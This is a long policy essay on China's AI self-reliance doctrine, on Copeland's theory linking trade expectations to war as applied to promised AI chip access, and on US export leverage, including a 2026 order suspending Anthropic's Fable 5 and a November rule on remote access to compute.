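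The same pattern appeared with AI. In August 2025, while planners warned against disorderly competition, Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese firms hoped to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in the western deserts. DeepSeek had judged the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best AI chip, inadequate for training models. According to *China's AI Strategy*, a consultancy paper (Balavadze, 2026), officials have also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

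Refusal affects Chinese companies differently. Huawei gains customers when Nvidia leaves, and MERICS reports that Huawei has access to up to 70% of SMIC's capacity, which other Chinese chip designers also want. Huawei therefore has a commercial reason to argue for domestic chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, have to train their models on whatever chips remain available.

State planning can also waste compute, and investment targets measured in yuan don't show the waste. MERICS cites an estimate that up to 80% of newly built computing resources stood unused, even as leading developers complained of a shortage. Local governments had hurried to build data centres before they had customers. Some of those centres have too much latency for real-time services, and Balavadze adds that Nvidia and Huawei chips are hard to run together.

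Beijing also applies the doctrine more strictly to some layers of AI than to others. The USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, observes that Chinese leaders have pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but have not yet put the same pressure on training methods, including distillation from American models. This makes sense because losing access to American chips would stop the next data centre, while a Chinese model already trained by distillation would still work if the American company blocked further access.

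The doctrine still leaves room for foreign trade. The Five-Year Plan lists "openness" alongside independence as a quality of the innovation system China should build, and a whole part of the plan deals with trade and investment. In chips, China buys what it cannot make while it learns to make it. The doctrine also isn't purely defensive. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects technological self-reliance to give China more leverage over others, and The Asymmetric notes that China can put other countries in a stranglehold too.

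### What Beijing wants AI for

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans across the board. In 2025 the government set a target for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027, though Rhodium Group considers the target vague and hard to measure. The consultancy Kreab, in its *Weekly China Insight* (2026), finds the new Five-Year Plan consistent with the goal of economy-wide use, because the plan mentions AI far more often than chips.

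Chan's claim needs some qualification. Trivium China notes that the plan promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, the first time a major national policy document has explicitly mentioned it. Chinese companies are bolder than their government. In July 2026, Zhipu's founder told staff that the company remained committed to AGI. Officials could also change their minds quickly if American models began to produce a clear military advantage.

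If Chan is broadly right, Beijing has less to fear from second place in AI than American strategists assume. A factory that schedules its machines with a model six months behind the best one loses little. China would therefore lose less by refusing American technology, and a promise of access to the strongest models would tempt it less. It would also want more in return for restraint, since it would have more to gain from carrying on if it could prosper in second place.

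Even this modest aim requires large data centres to run millions of AI agents on long tasks, and Rhodium Group thinks chip controls seriously threaten Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy. China therefore has a use for foreign chips that run trained models, whatever its officials think about AGI.

### What an offer would need

The self-reliance doctrine implies some tests for foreign offers, though no Chinese document lists the ones Beijing would accept. China must be able to keep what it receives if relations break down, and the offer must not take away the business that domestic suppliers need to survive, because China would need them after a break. Ideally, the offer would also help China make the technology itself.

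Buying some foreign chips can be compatible with self-reliance, because the damage from a cutoff depends on the share China imports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 units of compute and adds 40 a year. If a fifth of the new chips are foreign and Washington stops selling them, China adds only 32 and ends the year with 132 units instead of 140, about 6% fewer. If all the new chips were foreign, it would stay at 100 units, 29% fewer, and would have no domestic industry ready to expand.

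| American offer | Likely verdict under the doctrine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI stack as one package | Refuse | It would replace Chinese suppliers at every layer |
| API access to the best models | Refuse for important uses | The owner can end it at once |
| Rented compute | Use as a stopgap | It relieves the shortage, but the operator can stop it |
| Chips sold outright | Buy in limited numbers | They keep working, but large sales take customers from Huawei |
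| Open-weight models | Accept | Chinese developers can keep and change them |
| Chipmaking machines and the skills to maintain them | Accept eagerly | They build up Chinese production |
| Medicines or money | Accept | They create little technical dependence |

Under this doctrine, Beijing could also hardly agree to close its chip programme, or to buy only from American suppliers, in return for access that Washington reviews every year. A safety agreement would fit the doctrine more easily, because Xi's 2025 instructions included risk monitoring and early agreement on global rules. China could accept limits on dangerous AI without taking American technology in exchange.

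If Washington wanted to use technology as an incentive, the most attractive offer would be lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory production lines. Those would also help China catch up the most, so Washington is unlikely to offer them.

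## Would promised access lower a lagging state's reasons to fight?

A lagging state that can neither make the technology it needs nor count on buying it might turn to force. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leader's chips. If promised access made such moves less attractive, it would have a benefit that advocates of selling rarely mention. That benefit could be large, because even a short war between two nuclear powers could do far more harm than losing a market.

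Scholars have argued for over a century about whether trade has this effect. Liberals, in the academic sense, think it does. Richard Cobden wrote in the 1850s that free trade makes each country care about the other's prosperity, and just before the First World War Norman Angell called war between trading nations "commercially suicidal". The political scientist Richard Rosecrance later argued that modern states gain more by developing their economies and selling to the world than by conquering land. On this view, states that depend heavily on trade should be the least likely to start a war because they have the most to lose from one.

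Realists, who think states care above all about their security, expect dependence to give a lagging state more reason to fight. Because no world government protects a state whose supplier turns against it, Kenneth Waltz expected states to try to control what they depend on or to depend on less. John Mearsheimer expected them to fear blackmail in a crisis and to try to control the source of supply. The political scientist Jack Snyder, in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), notes that considerable evidence supports both this view and the opposing one.

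Copeland (1996) argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* that neither the liberal nor the realist view explains the two world wars. European powers had traded heavily for thirty years before 1914 and fought anyway, which counts against the liberal view. But realists have to explain why the same dependence had not led to war earlier. Germany and Japan sought war in the late 1930s, though they had relied more on foreign supplies in the 1920s.

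### The expected value of trade

Copeland's answer is that leaders look ahead. They care less about how much their country trades today than about whether the trade will last.

Copeland defines a country's dependence as what it gains from trade plus what it would lose if that trade were cut off. Suppose a country would produce 100 units a year without trade, and 110 with open trade. Its factories then specialise. If the partner later ends the trade, the country has machines that need foreign oil and no oil to run them, and its output falls to 85. Copeland adds the gain of 10, which liberals count, to the loss of 15 from the no-trade level, which realists worry about, and puts the country's dependence at 25.

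The expected value of trade ranges from a gain of 10 to a loss of 15, depending on how likely the country's leaders think a cut-off is. If they expect trade to continue, dependence gives them a reason to keep the peace. If they expect a cut-off, they may see war as the lesser evil even while trade continues. Copeland thinks this happened in Germany before 1914.

The expectation of future trade can also help keep the peace. Copeland credits the expectation of more American trade with making the Soviet Union more cooperative in 1971–73 and again in the late 1980s. This part of the theory matters most for an offer of AI access, because China would be judging a promise.

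The choice can be written as a short calculation. Let B be the gain from open trade, C the loss from a cut-off, W the value of going to war and p the chance that trade continues. All values are measured against a country that never traded. The country prefers peace if

pB − (1 − p)C > W, which means p > (C + W) / (B + C).

In this invented example, open trade is worth 50 to the lagging state, a cut-off is worth −60 and war is worth −10. Peace is then better than war only if the chance of continued trade is above about 0.45. The other rows change one or two of these numbers.

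| Situation | B | C | W | Chance of continued trade needed for peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 60 | −10 | Above 0.45 |
| Deeper dependence | 50 | 100 | −10 | Above 0.60 |
| Deeper dependence with larger gains | 80 | 100 | −10 | Above 0.50 |
| Other suppliers ready to step in | 50 | 20 | −10 | Above 0.14 |
| Deeper dependence and a more destructive war | 50 | 100 | −60 | Above 0.27 |

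If a government thinks trade has an even chance of continuing, peace is at first worth −5 to it, which is better than war at −10. After its industries have grown more dependent, peace is worth −25 and war looks better. The leader has made no threats and has only sold more. Greater access can therefore make matters worse if the buyer has no better reason to believe that sales will continue.

Advocates of selling want lock-in, which raises C. Deeper ties also bring larger gains, but in this example the gain would have to rise from 50 to about 98 to bring the required trust back down to 0.45.

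In this calculation, peace is worth 0 to a country that never traded and war is worth −10, so being poor and self-sufficient does not give it a reason to fight. Trade is better than self-sufficiency only if p is above about 0.55, or 0.67 with deeper dependence. A Chinese government that doubts American promises can therefore defend self-reliance as a way to avoid a position in which it might feel driven to fight.

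### Japan and the other cases

Copeland extended the argument in a 2015 book, also called *Economic Interdependence and War*. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three reviews of the book and his reply. The book covers 40 periods of crisis, war or sudden reconciliation among great powers between 1790 and 1991, and Copeland found that economic ties played an important part in 30 of them. He then judged how often each theory at least partly explained what leaders did.

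| Theory | Share of all 40 periods | Share of the 30 periods in which economic ties mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 65% | 87% |
| Realist view of trade | 28% | 37% |
| Liberal view of trade | 7% | 10% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because more than one theory can explain part of the same case.

By 1941, Japan's leaders had believed for half a century that their future as a great power depended on controlling Manchuria, and their navy and army ran largely on American oil. *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (Lehmann 2009) traces how this reliance arose between 1918 and 1941 and treats the oil trade as part of American strategy towards a rival. Copeland adds that alternative suppliers help a country only if it can reach them. The United States could both stop its own sales and keep other countries' oil from Japan, so Japan could not replace American oil.

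The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941. Copeland counts three rounds of Japanese diplomacy that year to get the sanctions relaxed. Japan moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. Many Japanese leaders expected to lose, but they feared that without oil their country would fall steadily behind the United States and the Soviet Union, and they reluctantly chose war as the lesser evil.

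Copeland also has a controversial explanation for Roosevelt's refusal. He argues that Japan would have used renewed oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was barely holding off Hitler. On his account, restoring access would have removed Japan's reason to fight the United States but given it the means to fight the Soviet Union. Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, points out that the embargo did make Japan act more cautiously towards the Soviet Union and return to negotiations.

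The timing of Japan's attack is a problem for Copeland, because Shea argues that a country driven by fear of losing trade should strike before it loses the trade, and Japan struck four months afterwards. Copeland replies that great powers know how dangerous a spiral of distrust can be, so they try diplomacy first. History News Network's *How FDR prepared for a war he thought might be inevitable* raises another difficulty. It dates Japan's decision to advance southwards, at the risk of war with the United States, to early July 1941, weeks before the oil embargo. A defender of Copeland could answer that Washington had been restricting sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal since 1940, so Tokyo already had reason for pessimism. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to say which restriction was decisive.

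The other explanation for Pearl Harbor is Japan's domestic politics. Benjamin Fordham, the book's harshest reviewer, notes that assassinations and other pressures had helped select leaders who cared more about great-power status than about the likelihood of defeat. A different cabinet facing the same embargo might have compromised. Copeland answers that opinion in Tokyo was divided until late 1941 and that those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks.

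### What critics and statistics add

Copeland's 40 cases nearly all involve a crisis, a war or the end of a long rivalry. Fordham objects that this leaves out great powers that got along, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, make the same criticism. If trade prevents wars, a list of crises will miss the wars it prevented. Copeland did study the years leading up to each crisis, which helps a little. This bias is encouraging for an offer of AI access, since trade may have done more for peace than his low score for the liberal view suggests.

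A more serious weakness, which Copeland concedes, is that nobody can measure what leaders expected. He relies on what they wrote and said in private, which is reasonable when the archives are open and the historian knows the outcome, but gives little help in advance. Without a measure, the theory can also be stretched to fit more cases. According to a review from the Independent Institute, his later work on American foreign policy explains even the Spanish-American War of 1898 by American leaders' falling trade expectations as European powers colonised Africa and China.

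*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) criticizes studies like Copeland's for not tracing expectations back to objective features of the international system. In its theory, a stronger state may hold back a weaker state's economic growth, and the weaker state may choose war to escape the constraint. Its main case is also the Second World War. Applied to AI, the argument suggests that the chip controls themselves create the danger of war, and that a promise of future access would do little to reduce it while the controls stayed in place.

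Statistical studies disagree on whether trade dependence reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries with more trade relative to their output had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri measured each partner's share in the other's total trade and found that heavy dependence raised the risk of disputes, while evenly balanced dependence lowered it. Morelli and Sonno measured the trade between two countries as a share of all the trade that either of them does. In four versions of their test, greater dependence went with fewer conflicts. The effect weakened as the distance between the two countries grew.

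These results are all hard to apply to China and the United States, whose capitals are about 11,000 kilometres apart, and most disputes in such data are far smaller than a war between great powers. Other studies that Morelli and Sonno survey find that the calming effect of trade depends on conditions such as democracy, strong enforcement of contracts, low trade barriers or a small state-owned sector. Copeland reads these conditions as rough signs that leaders expect trade to last. China and the United States lack at least some of them.

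Morelli and Sonno's result can be reconciled with the calculation above, in which a distrustful state is safer if it does not depend on its rival, if most pairs of countries in the data trusted each other enough. In the illustration, peace with trade is worth 39 at p = 0.9 and −16 at p = 0.4, compared with 0 for self-sufficiency. An average over many ordinary trading partners is therefore weak evidence about two governments that openly prepare for a cut-off.

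Shea also objects that a country that loses its trade can rebuild its own industry, so the loss is temporary. Copeland replies that great powers care about their position relative to others. In his example, a country that returns to its original level of 100 after five years has still fallen behind if its rivals have grown to 120, 130 and 115. An AI race would strengthen his point, because a country may lose a year of computing power just as the leader's systems begin to improve themselves.

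### From oil to chips

Copeland's book applies the theory to relations between the United States and China, but it appeared seven years before the October 2022 chip controls. In his reply to the reviewers, he suggested that trade had helped the two countries stay fairly cooperative since 1985. In his account, the United States accepted that China gained more from the trade in exchange for influence and good behaviour. His critic Richard Maass doubted that a rational state would accept this bargain, since its partner would grow stronger and harder to influence. Washington's later policy on chips looks closer to Maass's view.

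Extending Copeland's theory to AI is an inference, although the consultant Paul Triolo makes a similar argument. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he argues that the chip controls, together with the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive advantage, raise the risk of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building it with chips made in Taiwan, he writes, it might act against Taiwan in a way it would otherwise not have considered. He doesn't use Copeland's theory, and his argument rests on two separate fears, that China will lose access to chips and that the leader will become too powerful.

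An offer of access mainly addresses the fear of losing chips. Its effect depends on the three quantities in the calculation. The gain to China could be large, because its government wants AI throughout the economy but lacks enough chips to run it. The loss from a cut-off, C, stays low as long as Beijing limits its purchases of American chips.

The main weakness of promised access is that it may not last. Washington has changed its chip rules repeatedly, and the trade truce with China runs only to 10 January 2027. Morelli and Sonno list six developments that, in Copeland's account, can make a supplier unreliable. Two apply closely to AI: the supplier may start to fear its customer's growth, and its legislature may reject its executive's deals. Copeland's example is the détente of the early 1970s. Struggles in Congress between 1972 and 1974 undermined the trade that the White House had led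 Moscow to expect, and Cold War rivalry picked up again. Chinese planners in 2026 can see members of Congress trying to restrict chip sales that the administration has allowed.

That planner may know the theory too. Hu (2021), a doctoral student at Peking University, explained it at length in a Chinese journal of international strategy.

If the aim is peace, making a cut-off less painful for the buyer is, under this calculation, better than the offer that advocates of selling prefer, because promises about the next decade are hard to believe. The leader could let the buyer stockpile chips, help it keep software that runs on other suppliers' machines, or stop punishing third countries that supply it. In the illustration, cutting C from 60 to 20 lowers the trust needed for peace from 0.45 to 0.14, but it also gives up most of the leader's leverage.

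Access may also directly lower the value of war. Chinese companies would lose more from a war that damaged Taiwan's chip factories if they were allowed to buy the best chips made there. If that extra loss were worth 20, the value of war in the starting example would fall from −10 to −30, and the trust needed for peace would fall from 0.45 to 0.27. The effect is probably small compared with Beijing's other considerations over Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory.

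American chips pose a problem similar to the one Roosevelt faced over the oil. They might remove one Chinese grievance against the United States but also improve the planning, drones and cyber tools that China could use against Taiwan. Advocates of withholding technology argue more generally that access would strengthen a rival's military. The Japanese case also suggests that access can make a war with the supplier less likely but a war with a third country more likely, and that the supplier may then feel bound to intervene.

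Once a war has begun, an embargo may make it larger. *Desperate Measures* (2020) finds that economically isolated powers tend to make riskier decisions, often launching attacks that widen the war, and that they frequently lose these wider wars. The effect holds however much the country traded before the war. An American government that cut off all supplies to China during a limited clash would therefore risk widening it, even if the United States had shared AI benefits beforehand or China had become self-reliant.

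### When AI itself moves the balance of power

The strongest objection to this argument is that it treats AI like oil, which a state needs to keep its navy moving. But advanced AI might let the leader find a rival's missile submarines, paralyse its command systems or build a working missile defence. A lagging state could receive every chip and medicine the leader promised and still lose its ability to defend itself.

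Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, citing an earlier book by Copeland on the origins of major wars. Copeland's theory of trade rests on the same fear of decline, so his own work partly supports the objection. In that theory, leaders value trade because it supports their power, so trade would be poor compensation if something else destroyed that power.

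Suppose the lagging state also expects to lose D because the leader's military power grows. Peace is then worth pB − (1 − p)C − D. A self-sufficient state, for which war is worth −10, will accept a loss of up to 10 without fighting. With the starting numbers and a 0.8 chance that trade continues, access is worth 28, so the state will accept a loss of up to 38. If the chance is only 0.5, it will accept no more than 5. A believable promise of access therefore raises the loss the state will accept, and a doubtful one lowers it, but neither is enough if the loss is 100.

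The two dangers also worsen each other, because the rival's trust is likely to fall as the leader grows stronger. In the example, the state can tolerate a shift of 30 while p is 0.8. If p falls to 0.6, peace is worth −24 and the state prefers to fight.

The best reply is that a promise of access only has to keep peace better than war, even if it does not cancel the shift in power. A war with a nuclear-armed leader might be worth −200 or less on this scale, so peace would still be far better even with a shift of 100 and an even chance of a cut-off. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other to stop a programme that looks harmless. They add that strikes or cyberattacks might fail to destroy it, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also report James Fearon's view that states could find countermeasures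 to protect their nuclear weapons, and others' argument that espionage would soon erode any lead.

This reply is a strong argument that a state would not deliberately start an all-out war, but mostly because of nuclear weapons rather than promised access. Access would matter more for smaller uses of force, such as sabotage of data centres, a partial blockade or cyberattacks on a power supplier, because they would do the attacker less harm and a government might think it could control them. In those cases, a change of 20 or 30 in the value of peace could decide whether a state uses force. Such attacks can escalate, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

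An offer could reduce D itself if it included the security benefits or power-sharing that some advocates of sharing propose, but a leader is most reluctant to make such offers. API access would do less, though it might correct exaggerated fears by showing the lagging state's experts what the leader's models can do. The leader's unreleased models, which matter most to a military planner, would stay hidden.

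Two past cases give some weak evidence that trade, or the promise of it, helps keep a declining power at peace with the country pulling ahead. Britain accepted being overtaken by the United States after 1896, while the two countries traded heavily. Copeland thinks the promise of trade made the Soviet Union more cooperative in the late 1980s, when it was falling behind. But other factors may also have kept the peace. Britain was worried about Germany, and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with unusual ideas. Both countries also had decades to adjust, whereas an AI lead could grow within a few years or less.

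### What would settle the question

Leaders in Germany before 1914 and Japan in 1941 expected both to lose trade and to fall behind in power, so neither case can show which fear led them to war. A fair test would examine states that expected trade to continue while a rival's military power was growing quickly, including those that stayed at peace. Promised access would look much more valuable if such states usually kept the peace, even without nuclear weapons, and would look like a distraction from the balance of power if they usually fought.

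For now, changes in US policy provide a rough test. The United States has tightened and loosened restrictions on chip sales several times since 2022, and American companies have released much stronger models on dates unrelated to those changes. If Chinese military pressure on Taiwan and cyber operations against American targets rise after restrictions and ease after concessions, that supports Copeland's argument. If they instead rise after jumps in American AI capability, regardless of chip policy, that strengthens the objection based on shifting power. Taiwanese elections and American arms sales also affect Chinese behaviour, so a few such episodes would prove little, and researchers would have to write down their predictions before the next policy change.

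The best evidence would be how Chinese leaders privately discuss changes in access, whether as a commercial nuisance, proof of American hostility, or a deadline for acting. Copeland could read such records from Tokyo in 1941 because Japan's archives opened after it lost the war. For Beijing, outsiders will have to rely on signs such as how quickly Chinese companies stockpile foreign chips when they become available. Stockpiling shows what buyers expect from Washington, but not what generals would do about it.

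## Can the supplier turn access into leverage?

A supplier has leverage when a customer gives something up to keep its access, for example by evicting a Chinese tenant from a data centre or removing Huawei equipment from a phone network. Being able to hurt customers by stopping sales is not enough. China is the customer least likely to give way, because its planners have spent years preparing for a cut-off. Most of the recent evidence comes from other buyers of American AI, who faced new restrictions twice in 2026. In June Washington ordered Anthropic to stop offering its newest models to foreigners, and in November it began requiring licences to export advanced chips to five more countries.

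### Where a supplier's power comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's dealings with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2% of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria, so ending the trade would have seriously hurt only Bulgaria. Hirschman called the power this gave Germany the "influence effect" of trade. It grows with the weaker country's gains from the trade, the time and hardship of adjusting to its loss, and the strength of the domestic groups that live off it. Germany paid Balkan farmers more than the world price, which gave them reason to want good relations with Berlin.

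In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that financial and digital networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everybody else already uses. A government with authority over a hub can watch the traffic passing through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between most of the world's banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure, and Iran then found it very hard to get paid for its exports.

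A hub is of little use to a government unless the government has the legal power to command the company that runs it, and officials who are able and willing to use that power. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States could spy through American internet companies but, unlike in finance, had no means of making them cut off foreign countries. In AI, Washington had long-established powers over chip exports, but its powers over models and rented compute were much less settled, and it improvised many of them in 2026.

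### Why a threat needs a promise

Iran also shows how a chokepoint can fail. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again. This time Iran stepped up its uranium enrichment. European governments opposed the restored sanctions, so the two rounds are not directly comparable, but Iran had also learned that making concessions did not secure its access.

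A short calculation makes the same point. Suppose a customer would lose L if the supplier cut it off. If the customer refuses a demand, it expects a cut-off with probability p. If it agrees, the supplier may still cut it off, with probability c, because of some later quarrel or a problem at home. Agreeing is worthwhile only if the concession costs less than

(p − c) × L.

With invented numbers, the largest concession a supplier could extract looks like this:

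| Situation | L | p | c | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| The supplier often cuts off obedient customers too | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| The customer has found a partial substitute | 50 | 50% | 10% | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 50% | 30% | 10 |
| The customer thinks the threat is a bluff | 100 | 20% | 10% | 10 |

Erratic cut-offs halve what the supplier can extract and triple the loss that even an obedient customer should expect, from 10 to 30. That customer then has a much stronger reason to look for a substitute, which further reduces the supplier's leverage.

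### How quickly each cut-off hurts

Hirschman's point about the time needed to adjust matters a lot in AI, because some cut-offs hurt at once and others only after years. A company that relies on a model through an API loses access as soon as the owner closes its account. It may recover within days if it has a second provider ready, but it may need months if it has tuned its products to one model.

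Refusing a chip licence takes longer to hurt the buyer because its installed chips keep running. The buyer loses its next expansion, so chip licences give the most leverage over countries that are still building data centres, such as Malaysia. Withholding updates takes even longer to have an effect. A data centre can run old software for a long time, but new models may run badly on it and security holes stay open. American licence requirements cover software and technology associated with advanced chips as well as the chips, according to the National Law Review, so the US government could threaten to withhold updates.

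Chips in large clusters also fail, and the supplier can block replacements because each one is a new export. An operator that cannot replace a failed chip must spread the work over fewer machines. Chipmaking equipment is more vulnerable to a cutoff because it needs constant maintenance by its manufacturer, a dependence that the proposed MATCH Act aims to exploit. The supplier faces a trade-off, since sudden restrictions alarm all its customers, while gradual ones give the target time to reduce its dependence.

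### The order of 12 June

The main primary source for the June decision is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, the day the company received the order. The government cited national security powers and told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

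Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at short notice. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic did not name the department that sent the letter. It said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible but gave no end date, so customers could not tell whether to wait or move their work elsewhere.

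The government's reasons were also unclear. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic had a product to defend, so its account warrants some skepticism. But the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so through a transparent process set out in law.

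The order was poor leverage because it came with no demand, so foreign governments could do nothing to get the models back. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the order fell almost entirely on Americans and on the countries that Washington hopes to win as customers. In the calculation, it raised c, the risk to customers who had done nothing wrong.

The order may still have made later cut-offs easier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls it an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If AI companies install such checks, the next order could spare American customers or single out one country. That would harm the supplier much less and make a threat against that country more believable.

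### How allies reacted

Few governments broke with Washington over the order. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries soon signed a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" as part of Pax Silica, the State Department's effort to build an American-led bloc for AI and chip supply chains. The European Union responded to the order by stressing digital sovereignty. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, called the pursuit of homegrown infrastructure "backward and counterproductive".

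The United Arab Emirates took a position between the two. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, and that it was too early to say what orders like this one would mean for the spread of American technology. Saif Khan, who advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, expected much of the world to lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models. But signing a declaration or calling for sovereignty commits a government to little, so purchasing decisions over the following year or two would be better evidence of how much the order changed.

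### The November rule

The rule on remote access comes closer to giving the supplier real leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 15 November and filed it for public inspection on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule's "interim final" status allowed the government to act without the usual prior notice and comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already binds them.

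The rule has two main parts. Under the first, data centres anywhere in the world need a licence if they provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of computing speed. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is about 1% of the number Washington authorised for the UAE in 2025. Operators can't avoid the licence requirement by spreading customers across linked sites or renting to a middleman. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply when a customer from another country trains a model for a Chinese company. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, is exempt.

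The second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to American-headquartered companies there are exempt if the shipper reports them. According to the National Law Review, officials deciding on licences will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with the Bureau on enforcement. Better enforcement should therefore bring these countries' companies more chips, which gives the five governments a reason to cooperate that no foreign government had in June.

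It is less clear whether American law gives the Bureau this power. The Bureau once advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and WilmerHale reports that the Bureau lobbied Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation recalls that the Commerce Department considered such controls in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the power.

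The Bureau now claims that an older rule already covered some of these arrangements, including data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half the compute. It wants companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deals contestable. A court might agree, which would shrink American control over rented compute. But a Malaysian operator that needs chips next spring is unlikely to wait for a lawsuit, particularly when the Bureau can blacklist it in the meantime.

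Domestic politics had a lot to do with the rule's timing. The government announced it just after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of helping Nvidia chips reach China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls. Customers abroad may reasonably conclude that their supply depends on arguments in Washington that they cannot influence.

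### China objects and Malaysia complies

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's term for applying American law abroad, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, suggested that the rule might give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip". If Washington traded the rule away, the five countries would have tightened their controls to serve an American priority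 that had since changed.

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five, and its ministers quickly promised to cooperate. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government said it would notify 117 approved data-centre projects so that they could comply once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV "We will comply". The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* adds that Malaysia had pledged to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve companies on Washington's blacklist, which means Malaysian authorities would be enforcing an American blacklist.

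The promised cooperation is hard to deliver. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Suppliers that use the exemption to ship chips to American-owned companies in Malaysia must send the Bureau monthly reports naming the parties, the product and the quantity, so Washington may soon know more about some Malaysian data centres than Malaysia's trade ministry does.

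The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, then said Malaysia would accept the rule for American companies but not restrictions on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This distinction is odd because American companies are exempt from the new chip licences, and the rule affects other companies most. Anwar may have meant that Malaysia would not turn away Chinese investors on Washington's behalf, which would mean refusing roughly what the United States most wanted.

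Malaysia also began cooperating before the rule. It had introduced new requirements for the export and transit of American AI chips in July, and on 12 November Johari promised a law to make data centres disclose the chips they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Earlier American pressure may explain those steps too, but the November threat cannot explain all of them.

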